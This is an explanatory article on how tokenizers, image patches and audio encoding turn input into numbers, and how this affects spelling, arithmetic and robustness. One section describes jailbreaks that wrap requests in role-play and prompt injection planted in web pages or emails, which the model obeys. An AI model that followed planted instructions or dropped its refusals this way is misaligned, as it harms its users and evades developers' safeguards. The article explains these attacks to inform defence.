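# How tokenization and input encoding shape the behavior and safety of AI models

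## How text, images and sound become model input

An AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns numbers into other numbers. Text, images and sound therefore have to become numbers before the first layer can process them. For text, a program called the *tokenizer* does this. It cuts the text into *tokens*, which are mostly words and pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the *vocabulary*. Images usually go in as a grid of small squares, called *patches*. Sound goes in either as a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment or as a sequence of audio tokens.

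People set most of the rules for converting text, images and sound into numbers before the model's own training begins, and the model receives only those numbers. Two messages that look identical on a screen can become different numbers, which makes them different inputs. If the conversion drops a detail, the model can at best infer it.

### From typing to bytes

Computers already store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard for characters, gives every character a unique number called a code point. Version 13.0 has 143,859 of them, according to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021). A companion standard, UTF-8, writes each code point as one to four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Unaccented English letters take one byte each, Cyrillic and Arabic letters take two, and most Chinese characters take three.

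Text that looks the same on screen can be encoded as different bytes. The last letter of "café" can be a single code point, which UTF-8 writes as the bytes 195 and 169, or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, which UTF-8 writes as 101, 204 and 129. Many tokenizers therefore begin with *Unicode normalization*, which rewrites such variants into one standard form. Some standard forms also turn circled or stylized letters into plain ones. None of them merges lookalikes from different alphabets, so the Latin "a" (byte 97) and the Cyrillic "а" (bytes 208 and 176) remain different.

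The next step is *pre-tokenization*, in which a hand-written rule cuts the text into chunks, typically one per word. In most tokenizers, no later step can join two chunks, so "New York" can't become a single token however often it appears, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TokSuite*, a comparison of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. The rules vary in small ways. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose tokenizer became a template for many others, splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the multilingual model BLOOM has no such rule. Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits and others into single digits.

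### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Within each chunk, the tokenizer groups letters into units, usually by *byte-pair encoding*, or BPE. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this method from data compression. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a back-up dictionary for anything else. Spelling everything out letter by letter would cover every word but make sequences very long. BPE is a compromise that keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces.

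The method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighboring units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate their program with a corpus small enough to work through by hand, in which "low" appears five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e–s occurs once in every "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s–t also occurs 9 times, and w–e is next with 8. Ties go to the pair that comes first, so "es" is the first merge. This merge reduces the count of w–e from 8 to 2, because the "e" after the "w" in "newest" is now part of "es". BPE is greedy, meaning that it merges the most frequent pair at each step and never undoes a merge.

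| Merge | Pair | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | l o w / l o w e r / n e w es t / w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l o w / l o w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo w / lo w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low / low e r / n e w est / w i d est |

The table leaves out the end-of-word marker that the original program attaches to each word. Four merges shrink the corpus from 79 units to 47. The vocabulary has 14 entries, ten letters plus four merges. The letters get the numbers 0 to 9 in order of appearance (l, o, w, e, r, n, s, t, i, d), and the merges get 10 to 13.

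To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and replays the merges in the order it learned them. It can encode the word "lowest" even though the word isn't in the corpus. The letters l o w e s t become l o w es t, then l o w est, then lo w est, and finally low est. The model receives the IDs of these two tokens, 13 and 11.

Now suppose someone types "lowets". There is no e–s pair, so the first two merges do nothing. The last two still apply, giving low + e + t + s, or 13, 3, 7, 6. A reader would barely notice the swapped letters, but they double the length of the sequence and leave only its first number unchanged.

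The typo "lowets" has a second problem. After the fourth merge, "t", "s", "l", "o", "es" and "lo" no longer occur as separate units anywhere in the corpus. A model trained on this corpus would therefore have no training examples for six of its fourteen vocabulary entries, and "lowets" uses two of them, "t" and "s". Single letters are common enough in real training text, but leftover fragments may not be. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found under-trained entries in GPT-2's vocabulary such as " TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building the username "TheNitromeFan". Such entries can make a model misbehave.

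GPT-2 and most of its successors run BPE on bytes instead of letters. The vocabulary starts with the possible byte values, so it can encode any text, including characters that were missing from the tokenizer's training text. Tokenizers without these byte values can't represent some characters. Google's T5 tokenizer, for example, can't represent curly braces, which makes T5 a poor choice for many programming languages, as Altıntaş and colleagues note.

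### The alternatives to BPE

WordPiece, the tokenization method used in Google's BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs. At each step it merges the pair that most improves a simple language model's fit to the training text, whereas BPE merges the most frequent pair. To encode a word, it works from left to right, taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches at each point.

Unigram, introduced in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), works in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with far too many candidate pieces, assigns each a probability, and repeatedly removes those whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text. Each round keeps perhaps 80% of the candidates, always including the single characters. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so Unigram can rank several ways of splitting the same word, whereas BPE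 gives only one.

Byte-level models use UTF-8 bytes directly instead of a learned vocabulary. ByT5, Google's byte-level version of T5, needs only 259 entries, compared with more than 256,000 in the largest vocabularies that Altıntaş and colleagues tested. However, byte-level input sequences are longer, and they are much longer for scripts that use three bytes per character than for English. *Between words and characters* points out that bytes are still a tokenization, which a standards committee designed with no linguistic aim beyond covering everything.

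(SentencePiece, a name that often appears in such lists, is a software package that offers both BPE and Unigram.)

### One text, many token sequences

The tokenizer produces one token sequence for "lowest", but the toy vocabulary allows others. The first half can be low, lo + w or l + o + w, and the second half can be est, es + t or e + s + t. No token spans both halves, so 3 × 3 = 9 sequences spell the word. Repeating "lowest" twice in a row allows 81 sequences, and repeating it ten times allows about 3.5 billion. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

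Real vocabularies allow many more ways to split the same text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to write the word "Tokens" with the vocabulary of Meta's language model Llama 2, and more than 10^267 ways to write their paper's abstract. That is too many to list, but each split is a path through a diagram whose nodes are positions in the string and whose arrows are tokens, and a program can count the paths quickly without listing them.

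The sequence that the tokenizer produces for a text is the *canonical tokenization*. Any other sequence that spells out the same text is a *non-canonical tokenization*. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into Tok + ens, so Tok + en + s is non-canonical. Researchers mostly study two kinds of non-canonical tokenization, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines both. A random tokenization is drawn with equal probability from all the possible splits, and the character-level tokenization breaks the text into single characters.

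A single vocabulary can encode the same text as several different sequences of token IDs. Kudo gives the example of "Hello World", which can become 13586, 137, 255 or 320, 7363, 255, among others. Kudo observes that a translation model treats these sequences as completely different inputs. The model might still learn to produce similar outputs for them, but the encoding doesn't guarantee it.

A model can assign a low probability to the canonical split of a word. In an example from Geh and colleagues, the canonical split of "Hypnopaturist" is Hyp + nop + atu + rist, which gets 0.04% of the probability the model assigns to the word, while Hyp + no + patu + rist gets 99.48%. For most text, though, the canonical sequence has nearly all the probability. Models also generate non-canonical sequences, mainly in code and in languages other than English, and they generate more of them as the output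 gets longer. A person typing into a chat window can't choose a different split, because the tokenizer always converts the text into the canonical sequence. Choosing one requires access to the token numbers.

### From token numbers to embeddings

Token numbers are labels, like the numbers on football shirts, so comparing their sizes or doing arithmetic on them would be meaningless. The model instead uses each token number to look up a row in a table that has one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The translation models of Sennrich and colleagues used 620 numbers per token.

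The rows usually start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens with similar uses have similar rows. How a word is split affects how the model represents its meaning. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that if "dogs" is split into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but has to combine it with a plural ending. If "dogs" is one token, a single row has to encode both the animal and the plural. In either case, the rows don't explicitly encode the letters.

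A sequence of embeddings, together with information about the order of the tokens, is what enters the first layer.

### Pictures as patches

Most language models today are *transformers*, networks in which every position in the sequence can use information from every other. The computation this takes grows with the square of the sequence's length, which rules out treating each pixel of a photograph as a token. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead cut the picture into squares and treated each square as a token. Their Vision Transformer is the basic design for turning pictures into transformer input.

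A picture of height H and width W, divided into patches of P by P pixels, has HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 picture in 16 by 16 patches has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 768 numbers. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) compares the 196 patches with the picture's 50,176 pixels. There are about 38,000 pairs of positions when using patches and 2.5 billion when using pixels.

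The model multiplies the 768 numbers of each patch by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding. It then adds a learned list of numbers that represents the patch's position. At the start of training, these position numbers hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from examples that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

Cutting the picture into patches loses no information, since 196 patches of 768 values each contain all the color values in the picture. Information is lost earlier, when software shrinks a large photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. With the same patch size, a bigger picture produces a longer sequence, so a 512 by 512 picture becomes 1,024 patches.

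A slight change to one pixel of an image only slightly changes the embedding of its patch, because patches are not looked up in a table. Text tokens are, so changing a token selects a different row of the table, and nothing a person can type falls between two rows. This difference matters a good deal for security. An attacker who controls an image can change the model's input by amounts too small for a person to notice, while one who can only type must change it by at least a whole token.

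### Sound as a spectrogram or as tokens

A microphone produces a *waveform*, a list of air-pressure readings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, turns the waveform into a *spectrogram*. The software first converts the recording to 16,000 readings per second, so a 30-second segment has 480,000. It then computes the sound's power at each frequency in 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. Filters pool the frequencies into 80 bands, and a logarithm compresses the range between loud and quiet.

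The bands are narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch, roughly as in human hearing. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) gives the formula for their spacing, the mel scale: mel(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 covers about 20. Half a minute of sound becomes 3,000 frames of 80 numbers each, half as many numbers as went in. This conversion loses information, unlike cutting a picture into patches. It discards fine differences between high frequencies and the exact timing of the waves within each frame.

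The other route converts sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon et al., 2025) describes the standard method. A neural network, the encoder, turns each short frame of the waveform into a list of numbers. A quantizer then finds a close match in a fixed set of stored lists, the codebook, and passes on only the match's index. Most systems use several codebooks in a row, each encoding what the previous one missed, so each frame yields several tokens. Frame rates vary widely. For half a minute of speech, the Mimi tokenizer produces 375 frames (12.5 per second), while one setting of EnCodec produces 2,250 (75 per second).

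Audio tokens suit language models because they have the same form as text tokens and a model can generate them the same way. According to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), continuous features keep more fine acoustic detail than audio tokens do. Recent work on audio tokens focuses more on compression and on separating the content of speech from the rest of the audio.

### Who makes these choices, and when

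The people who decide what counts as a token are mostly engineers, often at another organization, and they decide early. A language model learns from its training text in one long run, but its tokenizer usually comes from a separate, earlier procedure. That procedure uses a smaller body of text, which ideally resembles the model's training data, as Land and Bartolo describe. The contents of this smaller body determine which strings get their own tokens. A tokenizer trained on raw web pages may have an entry for "teh", which one trained on edited books probably won't have.

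Many developers skip even this step and reuse an existing tokenizer. Meta's OPT models, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 all use GPT-2's. The English-only versions of Whisper also use it for their transcripts. For the multilingual versions, Radford and colleagues kept the vocabulary size but learned new entries, because GPT-2's would have split text in other languages into too many tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues call tokenizer design an afterthought in much of model development, and the widespread reuse of GPT-2's tokenizer supports their claim.

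A model's tokenizer is hard to change after training because each row of the embedding table belongs to one token number. A new tokenizer would attach the old rows to the wrong strings, so the model would need further training or some other repair. For images and sound, designers set the resolution, patch size, frame length and frequency bands by hand, and training shapes how the model processes the resulting numbers. Audio tokenizers are more like text tokenizers, since developers usually train their encoder and codebooks separately, before training the language model.

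### Models and their safeguards

Models are trained in stages. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Further training on answering requests turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind used in chatbots. *Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. A *safety filter* is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content. It can have its own tokenizer, in which case the filter and the main model receive the same message as different sequences of numbers.

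A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Classic jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls this a failure of invariance, because the model stops refusing when the prompt's surface form changes, even though the harmful intent stays the same. That description applies equally to changes of spelling or encoding.

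In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because the user's request and the web page enter the model as one sequence of tokens, in which only a few reserved tokens mark where one speaker stops and the next begins. Developers use several layers of safeguards against it, in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that the success rate of prompt injection had been falling.

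## What tokens hide: letters, digits and unfinished words

The toy tokenizer in the previous section turns "lowest" into the numbers 13 and 11, which don't show its letters. Real vocabularies work the same way. In GPT-4o's, "book" is 3092 and "cook" is 171691 (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *STOCHASTOK*), and those numbers don't show that the two words differ by only one letter.

A model can answer questions about the letters in a word or the digits in a multi-digit token only from what it learned about those tokens in training.

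### How models learn to spell

Training text contains indirect evidence about spelling. The toy tokenizer splits the typo "lowets" into low, e, t and s. If the typo appears in the same kinds of sentences as "lowest", the model can learn that the token "est" is related to those three letters. Acronyms, rhymes and words that people spell out with hyphens also help. Training text contains little such evidence for rare tokens, so a model may be unable to spell them.

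In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured how much 16 open models had learned about spelling. The models had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers put each word into a sentence with no question about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the word from the model's internal numbers, and tested them on words the probes hadn't seen. In all 16 models, the probes predicted the first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than predictions based on simple clues such as the word's length. About 70% of that advantage was already present in the embeddings.

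In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that embeddings don't fully encode the letters after the first, and that the middle and later layers reconstruct the rest. This doesn't fully agree with the results of Acharya and colleagues, who found that the embeddings held about 70% of the signal for the last letter but about 55% for the first. Both groups found that later layers add information. Acharya and colleagues also found that asking about a letter produces an extra signal late in the network, which is stronger in larger models.

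Developers can also supply the spelling directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about characters to the embeddings. This improved results even on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

### Counting and locating letters

Models that have some information about letters can't always use it. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of four to ten characters. The easiest type of question was counting a given letter, as in the well-known question about the r's in "strawberry", and the models answered it correctly 77% of the time on average. They correctly gave the position of a letter's first occurrence only 44% of the time, and of its last occurrence 32% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, scored 89%, 65% and 63% on these three tasks.

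The way a word splits into tokens had little to do with counting errors. Accuracy correlated at only −0.05 with the number of tokens, compared with −0.31 with the true count. Tokens mattered more for locating a letter, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. This suggests that long tokens obscure the order of letters more than their presence.

Small open models can do much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" most of the time, whatever the word.

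*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to give the length of an English word without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 98% for single-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens. Longer words have more tokens, so that drop alone doesn't show that tokenization is the cause. A better test compares the English words with random strings of the same length, which the tokenizers cut into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for the words). Across all the tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Models would normally do better on familiar words, so this is fairly good evidence that large tokens make these tasks harder.

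The evidence on leading chatbots is mostly anecdotal. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". For TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026), a reporter tried the question on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model. It got "strawberry" right but found only two of the three r's in "cranberry". This shows that success on a famous example may not carry over to a similar word, but one failure isn't enough to tell how often the model gets these questions wrong.

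### How much reasoning and code help

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it spells "cranberry" as c-r-a-n-b-e-r-r-y, each letter gets its own token, and the model can count those tokens directly.

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning works well for large models but uses many more tokens. When asked to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, which don't reason step by step, never got it right, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored 94% and 100%. On the keystroke tasks, DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer and DeepSeek-V3 used 21. Cutting the reasoning short brought back many of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini restored 47% of texts containing lookalike characters at high effort, but only 20% at low effort.

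Reasoning doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues found that when the prompt included four worked examples, reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes from 95% to 89%. Their hardest task was to extract the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. Even with reasoning, the best model succeeded less than 7% of the time.

Part of the difficulty there is probably counting itself. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated items, such as a long row of a's separated by commas. They designed the test to minimize the effect of tokenization. Every model eventually lost count, and reasoning often made little difference. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items. Few English words have that many letters, so this limit can't explain a mistake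 with "cranberry", but it could easily explain failures to find the 1,500th character of a document.

Running code avoids both problems. To count letters, the model only has to write a one-line program containing the word. It doesn't need to spell the word, because it can output the same tokens it received, and the tokenizer turns them back into letters before the program runs. The remaining risks are that the model doesn't use the tool or miscopies the result.

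### Grouping digits

Long numbers have the same problem as long words, and where the tokenizer cuts them has a clear effect. GPT-3's tokenizer had no special rule for numbers, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. The later GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 does the same, encoding 1000000 as 100, 000 and 0. Other models, including PaLM, early Llama versions and Qwen, use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

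Consider the sum 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395, cut into threes from the left:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 | 207 | 991 | 3 |
| Second number | 487 | 727 | 848 | 2 |
| Answer | 133 | 693 | 583 | 95 |

The tokens of the two numbers line up with each other, but the answer has one more digit, so its tokens don't line up with theirs. Adding the groups and carrying where necessary gives 1336, 935, 839 and 5, but the model has to write those digits as 133, 693, 583 and 95. The token 693 combines the last digit of 1336 with the first two digits of 935, and each later token also combines digits from two groups.

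Cutting from the right avoids this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 |
| Second number | 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 |
| Answer | 13 | 369 | 358 | 395 |

Now each group lines up with the matching group in the other number. The last column gives 913 + 482 = 1395, which leaves 395 and carries 1. The next gives 79 + 278 + 1 = 358, with no carry. Then 492 + 877 = 1369 leaves 369 and carries 1, and finally 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. The model still has to work out the carries in advance because it writes the answer from left to right, but each token of the answer belongs to a single column.

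Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether the direction in which digits are grouped affects arithmetic in models from 2023. They couldn't change OpenAI's tokenizer, so they put commas into the numbers, which forced it to group the digits from the right. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the improvement didn't come from commas being a familiar way to write numbers.

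The errors followed a pattern. When the answer was longer than both numbers, as in the example above, GPT-3.5 got only 8% of the ungrouped sums right. In nearly all the sums it got wrong, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit starts the answer's second token, where the misalignment begins. Asking the model to repeat the problem with commas before solving it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

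Some developers have since changed their tokenizers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, and cites Singh and Strouse for this choice. The developers had to replace the first version of the grouping rule because it took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits.

The effect of grouping was still visible in GPT-5, which groups digits from the left. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add numbers with 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, where grouping from the left and from the right gives the same tokens. Many of its errors came from shifting one number relative to the other before adding.

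Single-digit tokens don't solve this. Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokenizers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, misaligned numbers more often overall. These models differ in much more than their tokenizers, so we can't tell from this comparison which scheme is better. Models also made carrying errors, mainly in columns that added up to 9 or 10, and these looked like independent random slips. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors of both kinds.

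How an answer is split into tokens may matter more than how the question is split. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers. They chose the tokens for the question and the answer separately, so a model could read whole numbers but write single digits, or the reverse. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, but models that wrote the whole answer as one token often didn't, because they had to work out three digits in a single step.

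Baeumel and colleagues' figures suggest that the input format matters somewhat, though they conclude that it hardly matters. Among the best training runs with whole-number answers, models that read single digits reached 99% accuracy, compared with 85% for models that read whole numbers. The experiment can't test the misalignment that Singh and Strouse found, because no number had more than three digits.

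### Prompts that stop inside a token

A tokenizer can also cause trouble when a prompt ends partway through a word. Suppose someone types "newes" into a model trained on the toy corpus. The tokenizer produces n, e, w and es, and the obvious next letter is "t". But the tokenizer always encoded "newest" as n, e, w and est, so "es" was never followed by "t" in the training data.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model the prompt " natural language processin". The model assigned the letter "g" a probability of 0.2%. In its training data, " processing" was a single token, so the separate tokens " process" and "in" indicated a different word. A space at the end of a prompt causes a similar problem, because most tokens for English words include the space before the word.

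People writing in English can mostly avoid the problem by ending the prompt on a complete word, and chat applications avoid it by putting special tokens between the user's message and the reply. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, a tokenizer may merge several punctuation marks into one token, so a prompt that ends after a closing bracket can cause the problem too.

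Xu and colleagues tested this by asking models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code, with the first part of the repetition already filled in. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued the text correctly.

| How the prompt ends | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a token | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Cut back to the start of that token | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Inside a token, with token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% |
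| Inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that they have simply learned the tokenizer's habits more thoroughly.

*Token healing* is a simple repair that removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model generate a replacement, allowing only tokens that begin with the removed text. For "newes", it removes "es", and the model can then choose "est". The method can fail if the problem goes back further than one token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model continues "Hello, worl" as "Hello, worlwide". Token healing removes only the "l", and the model's most likely replacement is "l" again.

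Exact methods don't have to guess how far back to go. They calculate the probability of the next character from the probabilities of whole texts:

P(next character | prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + next character) / P(text starts with prompt)

To find the probability that a text starts with a given string, the program adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that cover the string, including those whose last token runs past the string's end. For "newes", nearly all of this probability comes from the sequence n, e, w, est, so the next character is almost certain to be "t".

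Vieira and colleagues, Phan and colleagues (2025) and Hayase and colleagues (2025) have developed exact methods. Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, arranges the possible sequences in a tree, picks one according to its probability, and then lets the model continue as usual. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it needed only about one extra run of the model per prompt, so the added computation is little reason to avoid it.

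### Splitting tokens at random during training

StochasTok, which Sims and colleagues introduced in June 2025, changes the training data so that the model can learn what its tokens consist of, whereas the repairs described so far leave the model as it is. It tokenizes the text as usual, then picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two smaller tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same text. It repeats this step once for every ten tokens in the text. In the toy vocabulary, low + est might become low + es + t, giving the model an example of "es" followed by "t". The sequences get at most 10% longer, and the vocabulary stays the same.

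Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters, some with StochasTok and some with ordinary tokenization, then trained them all further on word games. The questions included which of four words has the most n's, which is the longest and which ends in "ad". The StochasTok models quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy, while the ordinary ones never came close. Both kinds of model scored about the same on standard language benchmarks. BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, gave only part of the benefit.

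The StochasTok model also learned to add multi-digit numbers almost perfectly, even when the researchers split the numbers in ways it hadn't seen in training. A model trained on single characters learned addition too, but failed on numbers split any other way.

Developers can apply the method to a model that is already trained. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 training steps beyond the original 30,000 were enough, and GPT-2 also improved markedly. These models are tiny by current standards, and every one was trained specifically on the games before the test. The results show that random splitting makes it easier for models to learn about letters, but not that a large chatbot would count letters better without such training.

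Random splitting might also help with unfinished words, though Xu and colleagues note that nobody has established this. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some multi-character punctuation tokens during training for that purpose, but they didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without it.

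## What changes when only the tokenizer changes

Comparing two released models can't show how much a tokenizer matters. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3 have different tokenizers, but they also differ in training data, training length and network design. Any of these differences could explain why one model does better than the other.

Models with the same tokenizer can behave very differently. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a model with Qwen 3's tokenizer and gave it easy questions with typos, unusual formatting and similar changes. On average it lost 26% of the accuracy it had on the unaltered questions, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost 11%. The tokenizer can't be the cause of that gap, so researchers who want to measure a tokenizer's effect have to train models that are otherwise the same.

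### Fourteen models from one recipe

TokSuite, by Altıntaş and colleagues, consists of fourteen such models and a test. Each model uses a different existing tokenizer, but all have the same network design, with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens: 40 billion of English and 15 billion each of Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The documents came in the same order, and the models started from the same random values, including the embeddings of any tokens their vocabularies shared.

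The test begins with 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible answers. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages, and the researchers added 20 questions on elementary math and 44 on science and technology. They then altered the questions in ways that change the tokens but leave the meaning clear to a person, which brought the total to about 5,000 items. The main measure is the relative accuracy drop:

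drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a relative drop of 0.20. The table shows eight of the fourteen tokenizers. "Noise" includes typos and scanning errors, and "styled letters" are Unicode characters such as circled or superscript letters.

| Tokenizer | Accuracy on original questions | Average drop | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled letters |
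|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| XGLM | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
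| Average of all fourteen | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The models didn't all train on the same amount of text, because some tokenizers fit more text into each token. The 100 billion tokens amounted to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's tokenizer and 477 for XGLM's. To check whether this mattered, the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text. The average drop was 0.24, about the same as before.

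Small changes in formatting could have large effects. All fourteen models correctly identified m^3 as a unit of volume. Only eight did when it was written with dollar signs, as in LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas, and only two did when the 3 was also in braces.

### Why the most robust tokenizer may not be the best

TokenMonster's first place is surprising because its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and its developer trained it only on English. Unlike BPE, it looks ahead before choosing a split. It also avoids having several tokens for one word, whereas Gemma 2's vocabulary has separate entries for "hello" and "Hello", and more for the same words with a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster's consistency makes it robust, but they didn't test this separately.

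The smaller drop for TokenMonster's model could also be explained by its accuracy on the original questions, which was the lowest of any model. With four possible answers, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that falls from 88% to guessing has a relative drop of 0.72, while one that falls from 76% has a drop of 0.67. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on the altered questions: 0.63 for TokenMonster, 0.65 for Qwen 3 and 0.67 for XGLM. By this estimate, TokenMonster's model was no better than the others at answering altered questions.

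The same problem affects another of TokSuite's results. Altıntaş and colleagues applied Phan and colleagues' method, one of the exact methods for unfinished words, to the TokSuite model that uses Gemma 2's tokenizer. The average drop shrank from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 0.86 to 0.65. The model therefore probably answered fewer altered questions correctly than it did without the method.

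### Typos and missing words

Altıntaş and colleagues attribute much of the damage from noise to small errors breaking familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Llama 3.2's tokenizer encodes the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") as two tokens, one for each word. If the space moves by one letter, to "güns ayısı", the tokens become gü, ns, ay and ısı.

Noise did more harm in the other languages than in English, partly because the tests differed between languages. The Chinese tests included text in Latin letters without spaces, which caused a drop of 0.53, and no English noise test was nearly as severe. Keyboard slips, which the researchers tested in all five languages, caused drops of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi.

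Some spelling errors confuse models without splitting a word into more tokens. Six of the fourteen models gave a wrong answer to "The number of days in a weak is", even though "week" and "weak" are both single tokens.

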